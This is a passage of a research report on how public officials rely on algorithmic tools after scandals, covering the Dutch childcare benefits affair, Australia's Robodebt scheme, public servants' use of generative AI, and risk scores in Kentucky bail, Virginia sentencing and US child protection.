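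*Algorithmic governance* reports a related experiment on child protection decisions with 842 top Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens. Transparency about the algorithm and human discretion over the decision both made the algorithm's use seem more legitimate. The experiment shows that researchers can recruit large samples of officials, but it measured attitudes, and an administrator may approve of human discretion without using it well.

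The gap extends beyond government. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, says that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. One advantage of artificial tasks for this question is that researchers can decide in advance which recommendations are wrong.

A useful experiment would combine the randomly assigned news articles of Longoni and colleagues with realistic files. Officials would read about a failed algorithm, a failed colleague or something unrelated, and then judge cases in which the tool was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Researchers would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong advice that officials override. If every official saw five wrong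 recommendations, each group would need somewhat more than 70 officials, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The 2021 experiment had several times as many participants.

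## What Dutch agencies changed after the scandal

The 2021 experiment has not been repeated, so the main evidence on what Dutch officials did next is about the agencies that employ them. Letters to parliament, audits and regulators' findings show which tools the agencies stopped using, which rules they rewrote and which checks they suspended. These documents only occasionally show what a caseworker did when a tool flagged a case.

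### How the old model went out of use

The Benefits Service last used its risk classification model in November 2019. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the agency stopped because it needed its caseworkers to handle a growing number of objections and complaints instead. In July 2020 the management team formally ended the model's use because it broke data protection law. The agency had not properly described the privacy risks or how it would address them. The managers approved the missing privacy assessment in March 2021.

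Neither step suggests that caseworkers had become sceptical. Managers took both decisions, and the caseworkers normally hadn't seen the model's scores anyway.

Doubts about the model may still have made it easier to leave it switched off, although the ministry cites only staffing. The ministry later admitted that the agency's earlier evaluations had covered the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield, but had paid too little attention to its purpose and overall results. The agency first examined those properly in late 2019, for an outside advisory committee, and never used the model again.

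### New rules for handling a file

The Benefits Service no longer sends the reminder letter that asked people for documents and stopped their benefits at the same time, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. It has also deleted all "treat differently" flags more than a year old, and made the rules for adding new ones stricter and clearer.

Both changes address failings the agency found in its study of 2,400 old files. Dropping the letter removes an unlawful shortcut, but it doesn't make anyone read a file more carefully, and a hurried caseworker could still forget the reminder. Deleting the flags helped people directly, because old flags no longer led to manual checks. But the agency described this as a clean-up and did not say whether new flags also expire after a year.

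In a May 2023 letter on its enforcement strategy, the Dutch Ministry of Finance listed further changes. A second official now checks some of the work, staff get more support from technical specialists, and the agency is setting up a system for staff to report problems to managers and politicians. This reporting system could matter a great deal, given the 2009 memo about staff who sensed something was wrong but had to follow their instructions.

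How much a second official helps depends on how they work. In Skitka's flight simulator, students in pairs followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone. A colleague may notice a mistake if they read the file before seeing the first decision, but probably won't if they only sign off on that decision.

The agency has not shown whether any of these rules changed what caseworkers do. If it repeated its file study with recent cases, it would learn how often staff now send reminders, phone applicants and add flags, but not whether their decisions are right.

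### The pause in fraud checks

After the scandal, the Benefits Service stopped looking for deliberate misuse. The Ministerie van Financiën calls this work "intensive supervision" and says the agency halted it in 2020 because of doubts about its safeguards and how carefully staff did it. By May 2023, the agency had received about 7,500 reports of possible misuse, and staff had registered and ranked only some of them.

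The ministry planned to restart the work in stages. Staff would first examine whether the people in the most important reports were entitled to their benefits. Later in 2023, they would start checking whether anyone had deliberately given false information. In 2024, the agency would start imposing fines or passing cases to prosecutors.

Ordinary checks continued throughout. The agency's software checked applications for likely mistakes and, at the end of the year, compared each childcare claim with the provider's annual statement. A caseworker took over only if the two did not match.

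It is hard to say how much the total number of checks fell. The old model no longer supplied about 14,000 applications a year for manual review, but the agency shifted some of the effort by assigning extra staff to check benefits before and during the year of payment.

The pause is the clearest sign of reluctance in the Dutch records, but the agency chose it, not individual caseworkers. Even a caseworker willing to follow every fraud flag had far fewer to follow. The pause protected people from a process that had done serious harm. It could also leave some claimants with more to repay, because the agency pays benefits in advance and overpayments could continue for longer.

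### What the 2023 strategy asked of staff and tools

The strategy clearly distinguished mistakes from fraud, which the old practice often did not. Staff may treat a case as misuse only after an investigation has clarified the circumstances and how far the person is to blame.

The ministry announced that it would start using risk selection tools again in 2023, along with random samples, because the agency could not review every application by hand. The agency was paying about €19 billion a year to 5.5 million households.

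Random samples of applications could make the tools much easier to judge. If caseworkers find errors in 30 of 100 applications that a tool selected and in 28 of 100 chosen at random, the tool adds almost nothing. Random files also show what kinds of mistakes the tool misses. And if caseworkers don't know which files are random, they have less reason to assume that the next one contains a mistake.

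The Benefits Service adopted a safeguards framework for its tools that it had developed with the tax administration and Customs. The framework mainly requires that people can trace how a tool selected a case and that the agency checks the tool systematically. In December 2024 the agency followed this with a "vision on algorithmic systems", a set of internal principles that it planned to put into practice over several years. According to the vision, the data that go into an algorithm and what staff do with the output are at least as important as the algorithm.

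These documents mainly set rules for the people who design and approve tools. They could reduce the number of wrong flags that reach caseworkers, but they don't explain how to recognise one.

### A new model for rent benefit

The Benefits Service began developing a replacement for the old model in 2020. It started from scratch and decided not to reuse the earlier examples of correct and incorrect applications, which reflected past strict judgments. The new model looks for rent benefit applications where the provisional amount is likely to differ from the final one.

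The Ministerie van Financiën explained in 2021 that staff chose the first indicators from their own experience. One was a stated rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the applicant does not know which figure to enter. An application that meets at least one indicator can go to a caseworker, who should deal with it within a month. Unlike its predecessor, the model does not learn, and its indicators have no variable weights.

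The biggest difference for officials is that the caseworker knows why the model picked the file and tells the applicant. The caseworker can then check that reason. If the model flagged an application because the rent changed three times, the caseworker can ask for the contract and clear the application if the latest figure is right. With the old model, a caseworker could only look for anything that might be wrong.

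But the same information can also lead to automation bias. A caseworker might assume that the rent must be wrong because the model flagged it, or check only the rent and overlook a mistake in the income. The design therefore gives diligent officials useful information but doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

In September 2021 the agency decided to try the model on 500 applications, partly to learn what caseworkers and applicants thought of the new approach. Their opinions are useful but cannot show how often caseworkers dismissed mistaken flags.

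Progress has been slow. In 2023 the agency was assessing the model's effects on human rights. In December 2024 it was running a second pilot to test whether the model worked and to finish the human rights and privacy assessments. The ministry had promised to inform parliament before the model went into regular use. The enforcement section of the ministry's July 2026 progress letter does not mention the model, which suggests that it was still not in regular use.

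The delay may reflect caution after the scandal, but it may also have other causes. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reports in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) that the finance ministry must cut staff while much of its workforce is repairing past mistakes. Outdated computer systems also limit what the ministry can introduce.

### Corrections that parents can stop

While the rent model remained in development, the Benefits Service expanded a simpler method for childcare benefit. If reliable data from a childcare provider show that a parent is claiming for too many hours or too high a rate, the agency lowers the monthly payments during the year. It first writes to the parent, who has three weeks to stop the change. Parents can also correct the figures later, but by then they will have received at least one payment based on the agency's figures.

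The Ministerie van Financiën expected to send between 5,500 and 9,000 of these letters in 2026. It calls the results of a 2024 pilot very positive because the corrected figures matched the final ones. However, that finding covers only the slightly more than 100 people for whom the agency could isolate the effect.

Under this method, parents check the corrections instead of caseworkers. Parents know their own childcare hours better, so they may be better at spotting a wrong correction. But a parent who does not open or understand the letter accepts the change by default. People also lost money under the old system because they did not reply to a letter, although a mistake now lowers a payment instead of creating a debt.

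The same 2026 letter shows how a neutral rule can still affect groups differently. Parents generally qualify for childcare benefit only if they work or are in certain kinds of education or training. The agency verifies this automatically where it can and selects some of the remaining applications for manual checks. The ministry says that having a partner abroad plays no part in that selection, but acknowledges that the automatic check works less often for applications with a foreign element. Families who submit these applications may therefore be more likely to end up in the group from which the agency selects, even if it treats everyone in that group alike. The ministry adds that its data are sufficient for the great majority of applicants, so the effect may be small. Figures on who gets a manual check would show whether these families are checked more often.

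### An algorithm for offering help

The Benefits Service remained willing to use some predictive models. In 2020, the same year it formally abandoned its old model, it introduced another to identify parents who were likely to face repayments they could not afford, so that staff could phone them and offer personal guidance. The agency soon had to suspend the new model because it lacked privacy safeguards, but restarted it in 2021.

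The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) describes a later evaluation, which found that the model gave too little weight to what parents could pay. As a result, staff were offering help to people who said they could easily afford the bill. In 2022 the agency replaced the prediction with a simple search that ranks parents by their number of outstanding repayments and takes their ability to pay into account.

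The auditors considered the result very valuable. Staff had approached 7,885 parents since 2022 and estimated that 80–90% of their contacts came from the algorithm. By June 2024, 1,841 parents had completed the process. Staff had made 1,086 changes to applications, which lowered the repayment in 536 cases and raised it in 296.

In this case, officials' doubts were useful. Staff spoke to the people the model had selected and learned that some did not need help, so the agency changed the model. This is a good example of an organisation correcting a tool, but it shows little about how well individual officials judged cases. The stakes were also low, because parents selected by mistake could decline the help.

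The Algemene Rekenkamer nevertheless found that the agency was still managing many of the risks badly. The agency lacked an up-to-date privacy assessment, a breach of the same law that had ended the old model. It did not test for indirect discrimination, so some groups might have had a smaller chance of being offered help. The auditors also could not rule out that a conversation with parents about help might lead to an investigation. The staff who offered guidance belonged to supervision teams and often did enforcement work too, and they stored their notes in the agency's main system, where colleagues investigating fraud could read them.

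The Benefits Service did not give these problems top priority, partly because the algorithm was used to offer help and partly because the agency wanted to develop a new predictive algorithm. The scandal had evidently made the agency more careful with tools that select people for checks than with tools that select them for assistance. Yet the old model's scores had also spread to other departments.

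### Selection tools at the tax administration

The tax administration, which had included the Benefits Service, still relied heavily on selection tools in 2025. It was using more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s, according to *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority based its findings on the tax administration's own answers.

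| Finding | Share of the selection tools in use |
|---|---|
| Selection criteria based on general experience | 40% |
| Selection criteria with a scientific or legal basis | almost 30% |
| Selection criteria based on statistical analysis | under 10% |
| Origin of the criteria not recorded | almost 15% |
| A person intervenes | more than 75% |
| No person intervenes | almost 15% |
| Privacy impact assessment completed | under 10% |
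| Human rights assessment completed | none |

The figures are somewhat rough, because departments seem to have classified criteria from expert teams differently, some as "experience" and others as "scientific or legal". The tax administration also said it had further documents, some unfinished or not yet in use. But even on a generous reading, most of the tools had no privacy assessment more than five years after the authority's report on the childcare benefits model.

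The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not accept experience alone as grounds for a selection criterion. Government bodies must be able to show in advance that a criterion is objectively justified, for example because it follows from the law or from a validated statistical analysis. The old benefits model illustrates why this matters, because staff had included nationality partly on the grounds that, in their experience, foreign nationals made more mistakes on their applications. By the same standard, the new rent model would need better evidence for the indicators that staff chose from experience. The pilots might provide that evidence.

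The authority also set out what officials need to make a real difference. They must have all the relevant information and be able to consider the person's circumstances. They need training and at least a general understanding of how the tool selects cases. They must be able and willing to go against the tool, and must not too readily accept its reason for selecting a case. If time pressure or a confusing system prevents this, the law may treat the decision as fully automated even though an official signed it.

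These are sensible conditions for diligence, but the tax administration had not yet shown that it met them. It could say that a person intervened for more than three quarters of its tools, but the authority told it to find out whether the intervention was meaningful. The tools without any human involvement may still be lawful, since some may have no significant effect on anyone. The authority asked for a plan to review all the tools by 1 December 2025.

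### Seven days without a fraud algorithm

The tax administration was only briefly cautious about one of its tools, which looks for carousel fraud. In this fraud, a company buys goods from another EU country without paying VAT, sells them with VAT and keeps the tax. On 20 January 2021, five days after the government resigned, the tax administration switched the tool off because it did not comply with data protection law. Seven days later, the agency accepted the risks and switched it back on.

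The tax administration then reviewed whether each of the tool's rules was necessary and proportionate. But the Algemene Rekenkamer found that, four years later, the administration had still not completed a privacy assessment or tested for indirect discrimination.

The staff who used the tool had a more demanding role than the old benefits caseworkers. The tool gives companies several risk scores, and experts use tax returns and public sources to examine the companies with the highest scores. If the experts cannot explain something unusual, they advise a regional office to investigate. The tax administration treats a company as a suspected fraudster only after several different inquiries have shown that its returns are wrong.

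The experts told the auditors that they were satisfied with the tool and would miss a lot of fraud without it. In 2022 it helped find six fraudsters, and the tax administration estimated that it prevented €522,000 in losses. That is very little compared with the roughly €1.5 billion that carousel fraud may cost the Netherlands each year. The scandal had not turned these officials against algorithms, although they may have felt that a tool for detecting VAT fraud had little in common with one that selected poor families.

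The experts' procedure sounds diligent, but the audit does not report how many high-scoring companies they cleared or whether they were right to do so. The tax administration had no plan for monitoring the tool's contribution and had not decided how well it needed to perform. It might not have noticed if the tool got worse or if the experts came to trust it too much.

A year later, the Algemene Rekenkamer found that Customs also needed to improve the algorithm it uses to choose which shipments of strategic goods to inspect as they pass through the Netherlands.

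### Two cities that dropped their models

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, for its own welfare benefits. It selected applications for closer investigation using 15 facts about the applicant, which did not include nationality, sex or age. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported in a joint 2025 investigation that an early version had wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city corrected this by changing the weight the model gave to different past cases. When the city tested the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city then abandoned it.

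In 2021, Rotterdam stopped using a self-learning model to choose welfare recipients for re-examination, after the city's court of audit warned of biased results. The city had used the model since 2017. The model's inputs included caseworkers' impressions of recipients.

Both cities acted on evidence about the model, not just on a general distrust of algorithms. Amsterdam's pilot is especially informative because it compared the model with the people it would have replaced. But a city that drops a model must still choose whom to investigate, and if officials make that choice, the city should test their selections for bias too.

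### Which changes could outlast staff memory

The most durable changes work even if a caseworker has never heard of the scandal. A new recruit cannot send the letter that combined a reminder with a stopped payment, because the agency no longer uses it, and cannot act on a flag that the agency has deleted. The end of the strict reading of the law in late 2019 probably matters more than either, because a family no longer has to lose its whole benefit over a small mistake. That change also makes it harder to measure whether caseworkers became more careful, since they would have cut fewer benefits after 2019 even if they had checked every file exactly as before.

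Written rules that someone must choose to apply are less secure. The law already required privacy assessments when the tax administration restarted its carousel fraud tool without one. Managers could bypass the safeguards framework in the same way if they can accept a risk and carry on. Outside scrutiny makes that harder, and the data protection authority and the court of audit have both examined the subject repeatedly. The stricter rules for "treat differently" flags also depend on supervisors, because a caseworker still has to judge when a flag is justified.

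Other changes depend largely on officials being careful. No rule can ensure that an official phones a confused applicant, questions a plausible flag or tells a manager that a tool keeps selecting the wrong people. The Benefits Service says it has invested in a culture where dissent is welcome and staff treat people humanely. Such a culture can also influence new staff, but heavy workloads can weaken it. In November 2019 caseworkers were taken off the model's files because of a backlog, and a future backlog could also leave them too little time to check a new model's flags.

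## Australian public servants after Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme could demand money from people without any official examining their case, whereas in the Dutch scandal a caseworker reviewed each application the model selected. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet notes in *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* that Robodebt did not use AI. The scheme used ordinary software to apply a flawed calculation to a very large number of people.

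### How the scheme produced false debts

Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight because it determined their benefit for that fortnight. The tax office only had annual figures from employers. When the two did not match, the Department of Human Services often spread the annual figure evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging spread her earnings across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

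Before the scheme, staff looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. From 2016, software sent out the letters, and recipients had to prove they owed nothing. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software calculated a debt from the average. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year.

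The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay the money. Under the scheme, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Bringing officials back would not have been enough if they had only checked the software's arithmetic, which was correct (26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000). They would have needed to look for payslips or ask whether the law allowed averaging.

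### Officials who knew or did not ask

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention this advice. Holmes concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent.

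Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. When tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, the department neither appealed nor changed its method. In 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services did not have the advice finalised. Front-line staff had also told managers that the system was producing false debts.

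In September 2024 a separate official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. These findings against individuals could make senior officials more likely to ask for legal advice and act on it. Front-line staff might instead be discouraged, because some of them had recognised the problem and their managers had ignored them.

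Staff still worry about how to raise problems with faulty systems. The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reports that Ikini Frape, a delegate of the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), asked at a federal inquiry into AI in October 2026 how staff could speak up about a faulty system, "as they tried to do during robodebt".

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet quotes Holmes's view that automation can make services faster, cheaper and more accessible "when done well". She did not conclude that governments should avoid it.

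### What senior officials said about generative AI

The main study of how Robodebt affected officials' views is about generative AI. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025), Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, most of them at UNSW Canberra, interviewed 37 senior public servants in executive roles at 22 federal, state and territory agencies. The 32 online interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025 and lasted 33 minutes on average.

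The interviews covered three topics: the strengths and weaknesses of generative AI, its potential for policy work, and what would make it safe to use. The report does not include the interview questions, so it is unclear whether interviewees brought up Robodebt unprompted. If the interviewers mentioned it first, the answers are weaker evidence that officials were already thinking about Robodebt.

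The researchers describe the scandal's influence differently in two publications. *Senior public servants think GenAI will boost productivity* (Dickinson, Hart and colleagues, 2025), an article for a general audience, reports that "many" interviewees said public organisations were still very cautious about generative AI because of Robodebt. The full report says only that "some" said the Royal Commission's findings had tempered views of what the technology could achieve. Neither publication gives a number. Several executives appear to have seen a connection, but it is unclear whether they were a majority.

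Even a majority of the interviewees would not represent the public service as a whole. The researchers looked for people who knew about generative AI in policy work, partly through professional networks and referrals. Executives who knew little about it, or wanted to avoid it, were probably less likely to take part. The interviewees also described their agencies' caution in hindsight, and nobody had asked them the same questions before the scandal.

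The executives had many other reasons for caution, including false or biased output, high costs, environmental damage and the risk of losing control of government data to foreign companies. Executives at agencies that dealt directly with the public were more worried than those at agencies with mainly internal functions, and they attributed this to the kinds of clients they served and the sensitivity of their data. All these concerns would exist without Robodebt, so the interviews cannot show how much of the caution the scandal caused.

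The caution also concerns whether to adopt a technology, which is separate from how well officials check its output. Generative AI has little in common with the Robodebt software, which correctly carried out a bad instruction. A language model may instead invent a fact in a briefing note. An executive who distrusts generative AI because of Robodebt may be showing algorithmic transference.

One interviewee said that most of Robodebt's problems "were at a human level" and worried that officials would not take seriously their duty to question the output of AI systems. Another feared that staff would defer to an AI tool against their own judgment, thinking "maybe it knows something that I don't". These comments are about diligence, but they describe what executives feared, and the researchers did not observe whether staff checked a tool's output.

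Some public servants were less cautious than their agencies. Hart and colleagues heard of staff who used unapproved tools on their own devices, and one interviewee paid for a personal ChatGPT subscription and used it for work on an iPad. A ban can therefore make an agency look careful while its staff use AI without guidance or any record the agency could examine later.

### How many public servants use AI

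From August to October 2024, just before the interviews, the CPSU surveyed federal public servants about AI. About 1,800 people in 90 agencies responded. Of these, 12% said they used AI to assist with their work, according to *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary committee report. More than 40% knew of AI being used in their workplace, according to the union's web page *Artificial intelligence*.

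Later surveys found much higher figures, but their respondents were different. *AI use surges in Australian public sector amid data siloes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 500 public sector workers by Appian, which sells automation software. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports a National Archives of Australia survey of agencies rather than individual workers.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
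|---|---|---|
| CPSU, August–October 2024 | About 1,800 federal public servants | 12% used AI to assist with their work |
| National Archives, September–December 2025 | 175 federal agencies | 87% of agencies used AI |
| Appian, reported in February 2026 | 500 public sector workers | 70% used AI in daily tasks, up from 58% a year earlier |

The union's survey and Appian's surveys must have reached different kinds of workers or counted different things as AI. Appian's earlier figure of 58% came only a few months after the union's 12%, and use could hardly have grown nearly fivefold in that time. The surveys therefore don't show that use rose from 12% to 70% in about 16 months. The rise from 58% to 70% between Appian's surveys is better evidence of growth, although the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

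The National Archives figure is weak evidence about individual public servants, because an agency counts as a user even if only one team has an AI tool. Only 15% of the agencies used AI to manage information.

In the first half of 2024, the federal government ran a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Only about one in three participants used it daily, according to the parliamentary report. In all, 69% said it made their work faster and 61% said it made their work better. But these are the participants' own impressions, and someone who missed an error in a summary may still believe the work has improved.

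Expertise seems to have lagged behind use. In the Copilot trial, 75% of participants who had received at least three forms of training felt confident using the tool, compared with 47% of those who had received one. These figures measure confidence, not skill, and people who wanted more training may have been keener on the tool to begin with.

*How public servants use Generative AI in their work* (2026), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarises a journal article published in April 2026. The article found that agencies felt compelled to adopt generative AI that they did not fully understand. But everyone who wrote the article also worked on the 2025 report, and the article's 37 interviews took place in the same three months as the report's. The article is probably a further analysis of the same interviews, so it does not show that expertise was still weak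 in 2026.

The largest survey of Australian public servants is unlikely to settle these questions. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Employee Census Explanatory guide* (2026), 149,668 federal employees, 80% of those invited, completed the annual census that closed on 5 June 2026. AI is not among the main topics listed in the guide, which include leadership, innovation and wellbeing. Large agencies can add up to 15 questions of their own, so some may have asked about AI, but the responses would not represent the whole service.

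The census includes an index of whether staff feel able to speak up, which is relevant to Robodebt, but all four of its questions are about the employee's immediate workgroup. Someone could be comfortable discussing a faulty system with close colleagues and still have their warning ignored by senior managers, as happened to front-line staff during Robodebt.

### Whether caution has faded or turned into rules

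Rising use of AI would suggest that officials had become less cautious if they were free to choose whether to use it and used it for the kind of work that went wrong in Robodebt. Neither condition clearly holds. The government has been making AI much easier to access. Hubbard (2026), in a speech published as *AI*, described a plan to give every federal public servant the tools and guidance to use it. More people will use a tool once it is on their work computer, even if their opinion of it stays the same.

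Most of the uses that senior officials described to Hart and colleagues also had little to do with deciding whether someone owes money. They included taking minutes, drafting briefs and summarising documents. A benefits officer could use AI to edit an email and still strongly oppose letting software calculate debts.

Union members seem to hold roughly that combination of views. The CPSU's leader, Rebecca Fawcett, told the October 2026 inquiry that 98% of some 400 members at a meeting had voted to pause automated decision-making in complex cases until the government introduced a clear and mandatory framework. Frape said that Robodebt had made staff apprehensive about such technology. The vote shows that there was still strong opposition to automated decisions while many public servants were using AI for other work. However, people who attend a union meeting on this subject are probably more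 worried than their colleagues, so the vote does not show what most public servants think.

Agencies' public statements offer some evidence that they have turned caution into rules. The Department of Social Services, whose lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, expanded its statement in early 2026, according to the department's page on the APS AI Tracker, a website that uses AI models to summarise changes in these statements. The department now says that a person checks every AI output before anyone acts on it, and that it does not use AI to deal directly with the public or for activities that significantly affect individuals. Staff must complete training in AI. But the department was still developing most of the measures that government policy required, with deadlines running to December 2026.

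Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, described similarly limited uses to the parliamentary committee. It uses AI to read forms and letters, route and transcribe calls, and answer customers' questions through chatbots. Staff check the text that the software extracts from a form against the original.

Departments can also loosen their rules. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* page records that until April 2026 the department banned fully automated AI outputs and did not allow staff to combine AI with its existing automated decision programs. In its new statement, the department says that it does not use AI for automated decision-making and that staff make all decisions. The change may make no practical difference today, but a description of current practice is easier to change than a ban. The department also dropped its commitment that the public would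 not deal with a chatbot.

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace relations tribunal, now uses AI at a stage closer to its decisions. In October 2026 it disclosed that AI helps with the first assessment of workplace agreements by identifying and sorting matters for staff to consider, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* page. The Commission still rules out using generative AI to make decisions under workplace law. But sorting can influence a decision, because staff may look less closely at an agreement that the software has classed as routine.

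Other agencies were using AI to select cases before these changes. The tax office told the committee that it uses AI to build risk models for identifying people who may not be complying with the law, and the Department of Home Affairs uses AI to predict risks in visa applications. These systems resemble the Dutch selection models more than Copilot does. Robodebt evidently did not lead the government to abandon automated risk assessment, even if some executives became wary of generative AI.

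The evidence therefore fits a mixture of easier access, new rules and continued worry about automated decisions better than a general loss of caution. It does not show that Robodebt produced the rules. Governments without a comparable scandal have also introduced AI policies, and the spread of ChatGPT gave them an obvious reason to do so. Many federal agencies were also not properly meeting their duty to report how they use AI, according to research described by Johnson (2026) in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*.

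### Missing evidence on checking

Neither the surveys, which count users, nor the statements, which describe rules, show how often officials notice that a tool is wrong. The Department of Social Services says that a person checks every output, but that person could be comparing a summary with the full document or just glancing at the summary before pressing "send". Either would comply with the rule as summarised in the tracker.

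Staff could also have less time for checking as agencies use AI more. Fawcett warned the inquiry that governments might mistake the extra capacity from AI for budget savings. If an agency cuts staff because AI drafts letters faster, the remaining staff each have more letters to check. Frape added that routine tasks give people a break from complex work. Officials who spend the whole day on difficult cases may be too tired to check carefully, though nobody at the hearing presented data on this.

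Services Australia could fairly easily measure how well its staff catch the software's errors, because they already compare its reading of a form with the original. Suppose staff correct 40 misread entries in 1,000 forms, and a second team that carefully rereads the same forms finds another 10. The staff would have caught 40 of 50 errors, or 80%. The second team could also count correct entries that staff had changed by mistake.

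The task would be harder for the tax office's risk models because no original document shows whether a taxpayer broke the law. The office would need to record which flagged taxpayers its staff cleared, then thoroughly audit random samples of both the cleared and the pursued cases.

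## How long changes in officials' reliance last

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that measured the same kind of officials repeatedly after an algorithm scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the Dutch civil servants only once, so they limited their conclusion to the short term. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, suggest one reason for the gap. Researchers can often get good data on what officials decide, such as sentences or investigations, but hardly anyone systematically records how officials use a score when making those decisions.

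The closest evidence comes from courts and child protection agencies with several years of records, though none of these records covers the aftermath of a scandal about an algorithm. Some show whether officials kept using a tool in a new way, and others show how long a scandal that didn't involve an algorithm affected officials' decisions.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to use a risk score in bail decisions, which set the conditions for release from jail before trial. The score predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. Defendants with low or moderate scores were to be released without money bail by default, but judges could decide otherwise.

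The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed this default, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time, granting release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants. The others could still leave jail by paying bail.

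The economist Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, found that even this small change eroded within a few years as judges returned to their old habits. She compared trends before and after the law, so other changes in the courts may explain part of the rise or the later fall.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated the first reaction more cleanly. Judges already saw the scores before June 2011, when they also began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright compared decisions above and below the cut-off, before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10–15 percentage points, an increase of about half. This is more than the four-point rise in releases, partly because some defendants would have paid their bail and gone free anyway.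 The data end in 2013, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted.

The judges changed their decisions although they learned nothing new from the scores, so Albright thinks the recommendation mainly protected them from blame. If that is right, the effect could easily fade. A judge who followed the recommendation and was still blamed for a later crime would have less reason to follow it next time.

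White defendants gained more from the recommendation than Black defendants with the same score. Albright found that the gap arose mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Suppose one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows it 60% of the time, while another sees 50 of each and follows it 40% of the time. Each judge treats both groups alike, but 52% of the white defendants and only 46% of the Black defendants benefit. An agency that looked for bias only within each official's decisions would miss this gap.

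### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. If the score was low enough, the judge received a recommendation not to send the person to prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just above and below the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

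Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac suggest judges did not find the scores useful. The judges may have been right, because the researchers found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Some overrides also reflected a different goal. The tool gave young people high risk scores, but judges were often lenient with them, in line with a long tradition of holding young offenders less responsible.

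In both states, officials seem to have gradually gone back to relying on their own judgment. A similar return to old habits after a scandal could lead to more or less checking, depending on what those habits were. Staff who had always examined each file would probably do so again, but staff who had approved whatever the tool flagged might go back to that.

### Fewer confirmed cases in American child protection

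In the working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025), Wu used national data from 2010 to 2023 to study American counties that adopted software for screening reports of child abuse and neglect. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%. The number of investigations did not rise, and the average investigation took 7.36 days (about 14%) longer. Wu argues that child protection staff under time pressure follow the tool by default and analyse cases less.

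Wu did not observe this deference, and other changes could produce the same figures. Suppose investigators used to confirm 20 of every 100 reports they examined and now confirm 17. The staff who screen reports may have deferred to the tool and sent investigators weaker cases. But investigators may instead have become more diligent and started to demand better evidence, which would also lead to longer investigations and fewer confirmed cases.

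One of Wu's results counts against this alternative. The share of confirmed cases fell for reports from professionals, which usually lead to more confirmed cases, but not for reports from informal sources. Stricter investigators would probably have confirmed fewer cases from both sources. Wu thinks the tools score some of the professionals' reports inaccurately. If so, because a tool that everyone ignored could not change which reports they investigated, staff must have given the scores some weight, though they need not have deferred to them.

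Following a tool by default also does not easily explain longer investigations. It should save time at screening, and there is no obvious reason it would slow down the investigation that follows. A county that introduces a tool may also reorganise its staff or change its rules in the same year.

The 15% figure compares the periods before and after adoption, so it does not show that deference kept growing. To show that, a researcher would need the scores and screening decisions for each year. If staff were deferring more, their decisions would match the scores more closely over time, even when the file contradicted the score.

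### How caseworkers discussed the scores

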